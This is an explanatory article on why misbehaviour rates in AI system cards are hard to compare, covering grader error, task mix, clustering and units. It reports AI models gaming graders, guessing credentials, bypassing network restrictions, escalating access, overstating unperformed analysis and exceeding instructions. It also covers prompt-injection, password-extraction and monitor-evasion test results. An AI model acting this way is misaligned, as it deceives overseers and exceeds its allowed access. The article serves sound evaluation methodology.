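# Comparing misbehaviour rates between two AI models when the grading, the tasks or the training has changed

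## How a flagged rate is produced

Companies that build large language models report how often those models misbehave, usually as the percentage of cases in which a model cheated on a task, misreported its work or got around a restriction. They publish these percentages in system cards, the long documents that accompany a model's release, and readers compare them with the previous model's to see whether behaviour has got better or worse.

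A flagged rate is the share of transcripts that a grader marks as showing a given misbehaviour. A transcript is the record of one episode of a model's work: the prompts, any visible reasoning text, the calls to tools such as a browser, and the answers. The grader is everything used to turn transcripts into flags, usually another language model with its prompt, a definition of the misbehaviour, a threshold for raising a flag, and sometimes people who check the flags. A flagged rate therefore depends on the model, the grader and the tasks the model was given, and a difference between two rates can come from any of them.

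### One figure from start to finish

Anthropic gave a typical figure in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about pleasing a grader in ways that strayed from the stated purpose of the task.

The episodes came from reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

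Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of this process. Tools built on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, condensed them by recursive summarisation (summarising pieces, then summarising the summaries) and rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during the process. The speculation they found took several forms. The model sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or worked backwards from a baseline score to the scoring formula and then optimised against it. It also presented answers that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, and wondered whether a task was a trap.

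Each of these steps affects the number. Because the sample spans much of training, 0.1% describes a model that was still changing, and the released version may do this more or less often. The tools cannot flag reasoning that is missing from a summary. Reviewers who start from flagged summaries can throw out false alarms but will rarely find what the tools missed. Anthropic's training review also does not explain whether the 0.1% is a count of automatic flags, a count of cases that researchers confirmed, or an estimate. In a hypothetical sample of 300,000 transcripts, 300 automatic flags would give a rate of 0.1%, but if researchers read all 300 and rejected half, the rate of confirmed cases would be 0.05%.

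There was also no earlier figure to compare it with. Anthropic called the behaviour an increase over what it had "anecdotally found in prior models", but that is an impression, so the size of the increase can't be calculated.

Later reviews used different methods. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used tools backed by Opus 4.8 to review summaries of about 1.5 million episodes, all from the final phase of training. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. Anthropic reported attempts to satisfy inferred grading criteria but gave no rate. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, an Opus 4.8 rater read the full transcript and gave a yes-or-no verdict on "verbalized grader awareness", meaning written reasoning about a grader or reward that the prompt had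 not specified. This category is much wider than the one behind the 0.1%, so the two rates measure different things, and Anthropic thinks that most of the flagged cases involve no gaming.

### Where the transcripts come from

Reinforcement learning produces a huge number of transcripts as a by-product of training. But the developer chooses the tasks in order to train the model, so the set of tasks can change between training runs for reasons unrelated to measurement.

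Fixed test suites avoid this by giving every model the same list of scenarios. In the suite for Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran 2,600 sessions per model on about 1,300 scenario descriptions. An investigator model played the user, invented tools and their results, and probed the model under study, while a separate judge model scored the outcome on several dozen dimensions. The published results are average scores on a scale with a maximum of 10, so anyone who wants a flagged rate has to choose a cut-off. The judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. For this reason, Anthropic warns that absolute scores partly reflect the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. The list is fixed only within one edition of the suite, and it had grown to about 1,600 scenarios by Opus 5.

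The remaining source is real use. Anthropic monitored its internal traffic and found Opus 4.8 trying to bypass a network proxy in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). This figure does not entirely reflect real use, because the monitored traffic includes evaluation transcripts and the proxy attempts took place during evaluations. OpenAI published comparable figures for what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. After people checked the automatic flags, the confirmed cases made up about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

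OpenAI notes that the rates are not comparable between models, and the difference in units alone would make it wrong to read those two numbers as a threefold difference. If every ChatGPT conversation had ten assistant turns and at most one flagged turn, 0.03% of turns would be 0.3% of conversations, thirty times the Codex figure. If the flagged turns instead clustered ten to a conversation, 0.03% of conversations would contain them.

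### The grader and the reward grader

Reinforcement learning also uses a scorer, which people often call a grader. We call it the reward grader. It scores episodes during training and so shapes the model. We use "grader" alone for the one that flags transcripts for measurement.

The reward grader and the measuring grader can reach very different verdicts, as the training of Mythos 5.1 shows. Some environments (types of task, each with its tools and scoring) asked the model to operate a computer. Anthropic found that the reward grader in a few of them inadvertently rewarded misbehaviour, in this case guessing credentials. Related cheating then spread to environments that the company had held out of training, and it removed the faulty environments from future runs. Repairing a reward grader in this way changes how the next model behaves, while repairing the measuring grader changes only the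 published number, because the model never receives that grader's verdict.

A review can flag behaviour that training did not reward. In one episode from Opus 5's training, a user asked the model to explain how some code worked, and the model fixed a bug it had noticed. Anthropic singled this out as an example of the model exceeding its instructions, and added that the episode "was not rewarded".

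The word "grader" can be confusing when discussing Opus 4.8's 0.1% rate, because it can refer to two things. The misbehaviour measured is the model's speculation about the reward grader. The grader that detected this speculation was the Opus 4.7 tools together with the researchers.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that careful people could settle, for every transcript, whether it shows the misbehaviour under a stated definition. The share that does is the true rate, θ. The grader flags a fraction s of those bad transcripts, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a fraction f of the clean ones, which is its false-positive rate. Every flag lands on either a bad transcript or a clean one, so the flagged rate p is

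p = θs + (1 − θ)f

The flagged rate is the number of bad transcripts that the grader catches plus the number of clean ones that it flags by mistake, divided by the total number of transcripts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build on the same identity. They write it for answers that a judge model marks correct, and use specificity, which is 1 − f.

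In a set of 100,000 transcripts with a true misbehaviour rate of 0.1%, 100 are bad and 99,900 are clean. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.02% flags 80 of the bad transcripts and about 20 of the clean ones. That makes about 100 flags, so the flagged rate p is about 0.1%. This happens to equal the true rate, even though a fifth of the flags are wrong and the grader misses a fifth of the bad transcripts.

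The flagged rate matches the true rate here only by coincidence. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low true rates and understates high ones. In the notation used here, the two rates are equal when θ = f / (1 − s + f), which is almost exactly 0.1% for these values. A model that never misbehaves could also have a flagged rate of 0.1%, if the grader wrongly flags one clean transcript in a thousand.

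When misbehaviour is rare, a small rise in the false-positive rate, f, can change the number of flags more than a much larger rise in sensitivity. In the example, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 90% adds 10 flags. Raising f from 0.02% to 0.04% adds 20, though few people would notice that change in a grader.

Human review of flags lowers both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. For example, a model grader might have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and reviewers might then check every flag, keeping 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. The combined sensitivity would be 85.5% and the combined false-positive rate 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, review would lower the flagged rate from 1.09% to 0.19%. A developer that added human review between two releases could therefore report a nearly sixfold improvement even if the model had not changed.

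Real collections of transcripts contain several kinds of task, and both the model and the grader do better on some than on others. Let wₖ be the share of transcripts that belong to kind k. The total is the sum of each kind's share times its own flagged rate:

p = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ = θₖsₖ + (1 − θₖ)fₖ

The task mix is the share of transcripts that comes from each type of task. Suppose a grader flags 0.30% of coding transcripts and 0.05% of mathematics transcripts. A collection that is 20% coding and 80% mathematics then has a flagged rate of 0.10%. If it is 60% coding and 40% mathematics, the rate is 0.20%.

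### How the rate moves when behaviour does not

The formula leaves three ways for p to change while the model does exactly the same thing on any given task.

The grader can change, which changes s or f. Anthropic (2026) gives a small example in the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. An improved pipeline for detecting cheating flagged three more instances on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, which lowered the model's published score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. The change in this capability score is trivial and came entirely from the detector, but a change of the same size would roughly double a misbehaviour rate near 0.1% or reduce it to about zero.

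The task mix can change, as in the coding and mathematics example. Anthropic found that verbalized grader awareness during Mythos 5.1's training was more common in agentic coding environments than in alignment environments, so a training run with more coding would show more of it overall. On matched coding tasks, Anthropic found a similar rate to Opus 5's. Instructions and surrounding safeguards are also part of the task. In internal use, Fable 5.1 may have distorted users' intentions somewhat more often when it passed work to subagents (other AI agents it directs), but Anthropic cautions that changes to mitigations and subagent instructions could explain this.

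Training can also change what the grader can detect. A grader that reads text depends on the model writing down its reasoning, and Anthropic's analysis of Opus 4.8's internal activations suggested that the model leaves some grader-related reasoning unwritten in a small but non-negligible fraction of training episodes. If a new training procedure made a model write down less of this reasoning, sensitivity would fall even if the grader stayed the same. In the example of 100,000 transcripts, a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 40% would cut the flags from 100 to 60, and the model would appear to misbehave 40% less often.

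OpenAI ran into this ambiguity with o3 in a test that tempts the model to falsify logs. The rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% at a late checkpoint of one stage of reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the deployed model. The rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%, so the model's outward behaviour in that test clearly changed. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

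When a model still speculates about a grader but stops writing the speculation down, the effect on its true rate depends on how the misbehaviour is defined. If the misbehaviour is written speculation, the true rate has fallen. If it is any speculation, written or not, the true rate is unchanged and the sensitivity has dropped.

A comparison should therefore establish whether the two models would behave differently on the same tasks, judged by the same standard. Someone who runs a service and has to deal with every incident may care about the raw total, whatever mix of tasks produced it. But that person can't tell from the total whether the new model is to blame.

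The question is whether θₖ differs between the models for the same kinds of task under one definition. When the shares, sensitivities and false-positive rates are equal for both models, the gap in p is the sum over all kinds of task of wₖ(sₖ − fₖ) times the difference in θₖ. With one kind of task and the grader from the example, a true doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the flagged rate from 0.1% to 0.18%, a change in the right direction but slightly too small.

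Those error rates can differ between two models even when the same grader is run on both. Fiedler found that the same judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong for one model than for another on the same set of biology questions. Correcting p for such errors requires human labels for each model's transcripts. A significance test will not reveal the errors, because it addresses only chance in which transcripts were sampled.

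## Why a statistically significant gap can appear without a change in behaviour

When one model has a flagged rate of 0.090% and its successor has 0.140%, the usual first check is a two-proportion test. The test calculates how often chance in sampling the transcripts would produce a gap at least this large if the two underlying flagged rates were equal.

The calculation divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that sampling luck alone tends to produce. For two samples of n transcripts each, with p̄ as the flagged rate of both samples pooled,

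z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

If the samples differ only by chance, z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time, and by convention a gap with z outside that range is called statistically significant. Many reports instead give a 95% confidence interval for the gap and treat the gap as significant if the interval excludes zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the two methods are equivalent and rely on the same assumptions.

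A large z makes chance an implausible explanation for the gap, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The test compares p₁ with p₂, while the reader wants to compare θ₁ with θ₂. To infer a difference between θ₁ and θ₂ from the test, the reader has to assume that p₁ and p₂ measure the same thing, with the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and task mix. The formula for z includes none of these, so z can't show whether any of them changed.

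### Identical behaviour and a z of 7.4

Suppose that each model has 500,000 transcripts and a true misbehaviour rate of 0.05%, and that the grader's sensitivity is 80% both times. Between the two measurements someone revises the grader's prompt, and its false-positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.10%.

| | Old model, old grader | New model, new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 250 | 250 |
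| Bad transcripts flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Clean transcripts flagged | about 250 | about 500 |
| Total flags | about 450 | about 700 |
| Flagged rate | 0.090% | 0.140% |

The pooled rate is 0.115%, which gives a standard error of about 0.0068 percentage points. The gap is 0.050 points, so z is about 7.4. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a trillion comparisons. The 95% interval for the gap, 0.037 to 0.063 points, excludes zero, which is the true difference in behaviour. Anyone who reads the flagged rate as a misbehaviour rate would conclude that misbehaviour had risen by 56%.

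The test correctly detected a difference between the two flagged rates, and fresh samples would show the same gap. But the gap consists entirely of 250 extra false alarms.

Collecting more transcripts makes a statistically significant gap more likely even when behaviour hasn't changed, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size while the 0.05 points that the new grader adds stay the same.

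| Transcripts per model | Expected flags | Typical z | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18 and 28 | 1.5 | about 31% |
| 50,000 | 45 and 70 | 2.3 | about 65% |
| 500,000 | 450 and 700 | 7.4 | almost certain |
| 5,000,000 | 4,500 and 7,000 | 23 | almost certain |

Because behaviour never changes, a test that worked correctly would have 5% in every row of the last column. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations. As the number of items grew, conventional confidence intervals contained the true value less often, because adding items does not reduce the variation from the choice of judge and prompt.

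A gap can appear even when the same grader scores both models, because its error rates can differ between them. Fiedler compared two models whose accuracy on a set of mathematics questions differed by 0.3 percentage points. When the same judge model marked both, its raw verdicts put one model 4.6 points behind the other. A second judge put that model 3.8 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero.

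### Transcripts that share an environment

The z of 7.4 can fairly be criticised for treating the 500,000 transcripts as independent observations. Transcripts from one environment share tools, instructions and a scoring rule, so one odd feature of the environment can produce flags in many of them. As a result, 500,000 transcripts from 2,000 environments carry less information than one transcript from each of 500,000 unrelated tasks.

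Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of transcripts per environment and ρ is the intra-class correlation, roughly the share of the variation in flags that lies between environments. When ρ is 0, transcripts from the same environment are no more alike than any others, and when it is 1, each environment counts as a single observation.

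With 250 transcripts in each of 2,000 environments and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.02, or about 6. This is equivalent to having about 84,000 independent transcripts per model instead of 500,000. The standard error grows by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of the design effect, and z falls from 7.4 to about 3, so the false gap is still significant.

The 0.02 is an assumption, and z depends heavily on it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation for success on two benchmarks. It was about 0.74 among variants of the same school mathematics problem. Among programming tasks from the same software repository, it was typically about 0.03, and between 0.007 and 0.073 for most of the systems tested. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.007 would give a z of about 4.5, and 0.073 would give about 1.7.

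These correlations are for task success, and rare misbehaviour may well cluster more within environments. If every flag in the example came from 1% of the environments, about 11.5% of the transcripts there would have a flag. The correlation would then be about 0.11, and z would be about 1.4.

A high enough correlation can make the false gap insignificant by widening the interval. The interval is still centred on 0.05 points instead of zero, because better error bars do not correct for a change in how behaviour is measured. Four times as many environments would double z and make the false gap significant again.

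Whether to treat the environments as a random sample depends on whether the claim is about these environments or about environments in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions ended up in the test, so some pairs of models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalised accuracy. In the worked example, a claim about only these 2,000 environments can leave out the variation between them, and z stays above 7. A claim about environments in general has to include that variation, which lowers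 z to about 3.

### A real change with no gap

A change in the grader can also cancel out a change in the model. The old measurement in the example produced 450 flags. Suppose the next model misbehaves twice as often, at a true rate of 0.10%, so 500 of its 500,000 transcripts are bad. The developer has also improved the grader's prompt, lowering the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.01%.

The grader now catches 400 bad transcripts and wrongly flags about 50 clean ones, so the total is again about 450. Misbehaviour has doubled, but z is zero and the 95% interval for the gap extends about 0.012 points either side of zero. This could be mistaken for strong evidence that behaviour held steady, because each figure comes from half a million transcripts. A loss of sensitivity could hide the same doubling. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 0.05% and sensitivity had dropped from 80% to 40%,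 the grader would have caught 200 of the 500 bad transcripts and the total would still have been about 450.

A fall in false positives can more than cancel out a real rise in misbehaviour. If the true rate rises from 0.05% to 0.08% while the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, the grader catches 320 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 50 clean ones. The total flagged drops from 450 to 370, which is a statistically significant fall (z of about −2.8) even though misbehaviour has risen by 60%.

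A similar reversal occurred with real models on Fiedler's biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but it scored 12.7 points lower on one judge's raw verdicts (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). That interval excludes zero, so a reader who saw only the judge's scores would have had no reason to doubt the ranking.

### What the test is still good for

A significance test is a simple way to avoid reading meaning into random variation. If two models have 45 and 52 flags in 50,000 transcripts each, z is about 0.7, so chance alone could easily explain the difference, without any appeal to the new training data. The test is also appropriate when the grader, its error rates and the tasks are the same for both models. Even then, it compares only these two models and doesn't account for how much the rate would vary if the developer repeated each training run. And a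 team that repeatedly tests a live stream of transcripts will see z cross 1.96 by chance more than 5% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a comparison of 500,000 transcripts per model can show no significant difference despite a large change in behaviour, even when the grader is the same. In the clustered example, starting from a flagged rate of 0.090%, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.041 percentage points. Since the grader catches 80% of bad transcripts, the true rate would have to roughly double to produce that rise.

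Much of the current advice on calculating statistical uncertainty in language model test scores goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population and recommends reporting a standard error with every score. When questions come in groups, the standard error should allow for the grouping. Doing so made it about three times as large on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller also recommends working out in advance how small a difference a test could detect.

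When two models face the same questions, Miller advises analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing the two averages. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so part of the noise cancels. An evaluator could likewise take the difference in flagged rates within each environment. This makes the comparison more precise but does not remove bias. If the environments' flagged rates had a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, pairing would raise the z-score in the clustered example from about 3 to about 4.3, even though behaviour had not changed.

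Later work has mostly refined how researchers account for sampling. Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual error bars, which rely on a normal approximation, are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or Bayesian intervals, which also work for comparing two models.

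The usual confidence interval for a flagged rate can be misleading even in a large sample, because its accuracy depends on the number of flags as well as the number of transcripts. With no flags in 2,600 sessions, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain to be zero. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 0.15%.

For tests with few sources, Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. When 100 mathematics problems came from only ten templates, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time, and the correction raised this to at least 93%. Resampling whole templates from the test reached only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how templates vary. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of models that grade safety, also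 uses clustered error bars, grouping results by test item.

These methods do not account for grading errors. Lee and colleagues note that frameworks like Miller's treat the evaluator's labels as true.

Messing proposes running several judges and prompts and including the variation between them in the error bars. In a safety test with 141 items, intervals that ignored this variation had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that included it. The intervals that include it better reflect how much a score depends on the choice of judge, but they can't show whether a particular revision of a grader raised or lowered the rate.

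The simplest advice is not to change the grader. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the former International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare models. Prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. The guidance mainly covers capability tests. It doesn't cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. Comparing misbehaviour rates involves both, but the reason for keeping the grader fixed still applies.

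## Listing what changed between the two measurements

A significance test can't separate a change in the model from a change in the measurement, so a comparison should begin with a written list of how each figure was produced. The nine-item list below is best filled in for both models before looking at the gap between them, because people look harder for excuses when they dislike a result. If the records don't settle an item, it should be marked "unknown" and treated as something that may have changed.

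| Item | What to write down | How a change moves the flagged rate |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The exact wording, and whether thoughts, attempts or only successes count | A wider definition raises it |
| Grader model and prompt | The model version, the full prompt, and whether the grader reads transcripts or summaries | Either way, through sensitivity or false positives |
| Threshold | The score at which a transcript becomes a flag | A lower threshold raises it |
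| Human review | Who checks which flags, and whether the figure counts flags before or after the check | Adding review lowers it |
| Sampling rule | Random, a fixed number per environment, or chosen because something looked suspicious | Choosing suspicious transcripts raises it |
| Stage of training | Which part of the training run the transcripts come from | Either way |
| Environments | The types of task and the share of each | Towards the rate of the tasks whose share grew |
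| Unit counted | Response, turn, episode or scenario | A larger unit usually raises it, because one bad response marks the whole unit |
| Failed or skipped episodes | Whether crashes, time-outs and transcripts the grader could not process stay in the total | Dropping them lowers it if bad episodes fail more often than clean ones |

The same transcripts can give different misbehaviour rates before and after human review. Anthropic checked Opus 4.8 for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, in tests of dangerous capabilities. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 780 transcripts from 0 to 10 for sandbagging and for being generally concerning. Five transcripts (0.64%) were flagged because they scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for being generally concerning. A researcher read all five and found no clear signs of sandbagging, so the rate after human review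 was zero.

In one of the five flagged transcripts, however, the model had reasoned that a grader would certainly mark one kind of error wrong but probably couldn't verify the other part of the task. Counting speculation about graders would therefore give a rate of at least 1 in 780, or 0.13%. All five transcripts came from a single task, so a sample without that task would have produced no flags.

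### Two reviews of training transcripts

A reader can fill in the same list for Anthropic's two reviews of reinforcement learning, published in May 2026 for Opus 4.8 and in July 2026 for Opus 5.

| Item | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Speculating about pleasing a grader in ways that strayed from the stated purpose of the task | Attempting to satisfy inferred grading criteria instead of the requested task |
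| Grader | Tools built on Opus 4.7 summarised transcripts and rated every summary | Tools built on Opus 4.8 summarised transcripts and picked out recurring or notable behaviour |
| Threshold | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human review | Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts | Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined noteworthy claims |
| Sample | Several hundred thousand transcripts | About 1.5 million episodes |
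| Stage of training | Much of the process | Final phase only |
| Environments | Unknown | Thousands, shares unknown |
| Unit | Episode | Episode |
| Failed episodes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Result | Roughly 0.1% of episodes | Some instances, no rate |

Only the unit is clearly the same in both measurements. The definitions seem similar but can count different cases, because a model can write down a guess about the grader without acting on it, or act on a guess without writing it down.

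The boundaries of the category may have moved as well. In the Opus 4.8 review, one form of speculation was presenting an answer that the model had not derived but had based on assumptions about the grader. In the Opus 5 review, Anthropic described similar behaviour under a separate heading, overconfident answers, where the model sometimes used cues in the problem to guess at the nature of the problem or the grader. In one example, a puzzle about folding a cube, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that the typical answer was B and that it would go with B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals on the faces consistent, though it had not done that analysis. A reviewer could reasonably put this example under either heading.

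The stage of training matters because the rate of grader speculation can change during a run. In the Opus 4.8 cases Anthropic found most interesting, the model reasoned about a grader without any explicit sign that it was in training. These cases came relatively early, and Anthropic saw no clear instances of similar overt reasoning in the final model. Mythos Preview, which reviewed a draft of the assessment, recommended checking a claim about late training against the released version and across the relevant types of environment. A sample from the final phase would miss cases like these. But for Claude Mythos 5, a model released between the two, Anthropic found that grader awareness increased during training, so a late sample could equally well have a higher rate than an early one.

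The way the reviewers read the transcripts also limits what they could report. A tool that rates every summary can be used to calculate the share of episodes showing a behaviour, but one that picks out themes only produces a list. The 400 transcripts read in full are too few to estimate the missing rate. If the true rate were 0.1% and the 400 were a random sample, there would be a 67% chance that none of them showed the behaviour.

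The two reviews support the conclusion that both models sometimes worked towards guessed grading criteria during training. The Opus 4.8 reviewers also had the impression that this behaviour had increased over earlier models. The reviews don't show whether it became more or less common between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It would also be a mistake to multiply 0.1% by 1.5 million and report 1,500 cases for Opus 5, or to assume the rate was low because none was given.

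The lengths of the lists are also a poor guide to how often the models misbehave. Besides its main findings, the Opus 5 review lists twelve kinds of behaviour also seen in earlier models, and the Opus 4.8 review lists six. But a larger sample turns up more kinds of rare behaviour even if none has become more common. A behaviour that occurs on average once in a million episodes has about a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300,000 and a 78% chance in a sample of 1.5 million.

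Two other system cards add some context but no second rate. The Mythos 5 review, from June 2026, would have been the easiest to compare with the Opus 4.8 review. It also covered several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training, and its tools were built on Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic described two of the same forms of grader speculation there, in almost the same words, as behaviour seen "as with prior models". Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 reasons about being graded somewhat more than Opus 4.8 does. That comparison has no figures, and it draws on evidence beyond the training review.

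The April 2026 review for Mythos Preview gives no rate for grader speculation, but its three rates for a different problem show how much a rate depends on the definition. Anthropic found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The summarising tool flagged a broader category, in which the model escalated its access after being blocked, in about 0.2%. If the next model succeeded equally often and its card reported only successful attempts, a reader who compared that figure with the 0.05% could see an 80% improvement that came entirely from the change in definition.

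### Units and denominators

The same card reports that attempts to circumvent restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's completions in internal use at Anthropic. The 0.05% rate from training counts episodes instead, and an episode can contain many completions. If an average episode had 40 completions and each attempt took up one of them, 0.05% of episodes would be about 0.001% of completions, well under 0.01%. The two figures therefore don't show whether the model behaved better, worse or the same in internal use.

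A ceiling such as "less than 0.01%" also doesn't show changes below it, such as a fall from 0.009% to 0.001%. Opus 4.8's rate of proxy attempts was under the same ceiling, although Anthropic judged qualitatively that the model circumvented most kinds of restriction less often than Mythos Preview had.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. In one coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. These are the results for two models that wrote out their reasoning and had no extra safeguards.

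| Unit counted | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 60.0% (24 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |

Each model faced 8,000 attempts, of which about 190 succeeded against Opus 4.7 and about 560 against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was therefore about three times as vulnerable as its predecessor when measured by attempt. It was very slightly less vulnerable when measured by scenario, but the difference was only one scenario, which means little. In the scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded, an average of about 24 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 8 against Opus 4.7.

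Both rates are correct. The rate per attempt is closer to the risk from an attacker who gets one try, and the rate per scenario describes the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. For misbehaviour, the rate per attempt measures how often the model misbehaves, and the rate per scenario measures how many situations can lead it to misbehave.

A single successful attempt can also change a per-scenario rate. With extra safeguards, the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5 in this test fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The increase came from scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic found that the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

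Comparing two models per conversation can give a different result from comparing them per turn if one model's conversations contain more turns or different kinds of turns. Anthropic gave several models a secret password and had an investigator model try to extract it, in 50 investigations per model. Opus 4.8 seemed less robust than every other model tested except Claude Sonnet 4.6 when measured by the share of investigations in which the password stayed secret. When Anthropic counted leaks per turn and separated the types of turn, Opus 4.8 was roughly level with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 had looked worse on the first measure because its investigations contained more turns with written reasoning, and a password that appeared in the reasoning counted as a leak.

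Newer models often work for longer on a task, which makes this a common problem. If every turn has the same small chance q of misbehaviour, independently of the others, the chance that an episode of m turns contains at least one bad turn is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a model has a small chance q of misbehaving at each turn, the chance that an episode of m turns is bad is close to m × q, as long as m × q is also small. With q at 0.01%, an episode of 20 turns has about a 0.2% chance of being bad, and one of 60 turns has about a 0.6% chance. The rate per episode triples even though the model is no more likely to misbehave at any given turn.

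Longer episodes can also make a model appear to improve. Suppose 0.2% of a model's episodes contain exactly one bad turn and the rest contain none, however long the episodes are. When episodes grow from 20 turns to 60, the rate per turn falls from 0.01% to 0.0033%, a drop of two thirds. Publishing the number of bad turns, the number of bad episodes and the average episode length lets readers work out the rate per turn or per episode.

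### Episodes that fail or never reach the test

Some episodes crash, run out of time or produce a transcript too long for the grader. Suppose the grader would flag 200 of 100,000 episodes if it could read them all, but 10,000 crashed, including 80 of the 200. Those 200 crashed more often than the rest because a model that tampers with its tools is more likely to break them. There are three defensible ways to report the result.

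| Treatment of crashed episodes | Flags / episodes | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grade them like any other | 200 / 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Leave them out | 120 / 90,000 | 0.13% |
| Keep them in the total and treat them as clean | 120 / 100,000 | 0.12% |

If a developer excludes crashed episodes and then makes its infrastructure more reliable, the measured rate will rise from 0.13% towards 0.20%, because the developer now grades bad episodes that would previously have crashed.

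Exclusions like these are ordinary practice. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Anthropic excludes attempts that ended in an error. In a related test, Minimal-LinuxBench, Anthropic had made its infrastructure more reliable since the previous card, which slightly changed the set of tasks it scored each model on. It measured all the models again on the new setup and compared them on the roughly 170 tasks that all of them had attempted. Comparing one model's figure from the new card with another model's figure from the old card would have meant comparing results from different sets of tasks.

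An episode can also finish without the model reaching the part that tests for misbehaviour. In a test of prompt injection in web browsers, Anthropic counted successful attacks as a share of the injections the model had viewed, because models navigate differently and some never open the page with the hidden instructions. Suppose a model views 600 of 1,000 injections and obeys 60. Its rate is 10% of those viewed and 6% of all attempts. The second figure would make a model that often fails to reach the injections seem safer than it is. For Opus 5, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the attack, so the two denominators are equal.

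Some misbehaviour needs an opportunity. A model can't edit a failing test in an episode that has no tests, so the flagged rate for that behaviour depends on how many episodes offered the chance. Recording the number of opportunities alongside the number of episodes lets readers tell whether the rate changed because the model behaved differently or because it had the chance more or less often.

### Version numbers that mark a break

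Much of this work would be unnecessary if each figure had a label that changed whenever the measurement did. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes such a label. Inspect Evals is the UK AI Security Institute's collection of ready-made tests for language models, and every test in it has a version with a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect results, for example a change to the scoring, data, prompts or time limit. The letter changes when only the way of calling the test changes, for example because a setting was renamed. Results from 3-A can therefore be compared with results from 3-B, but may not be comparable with results from 4-B.

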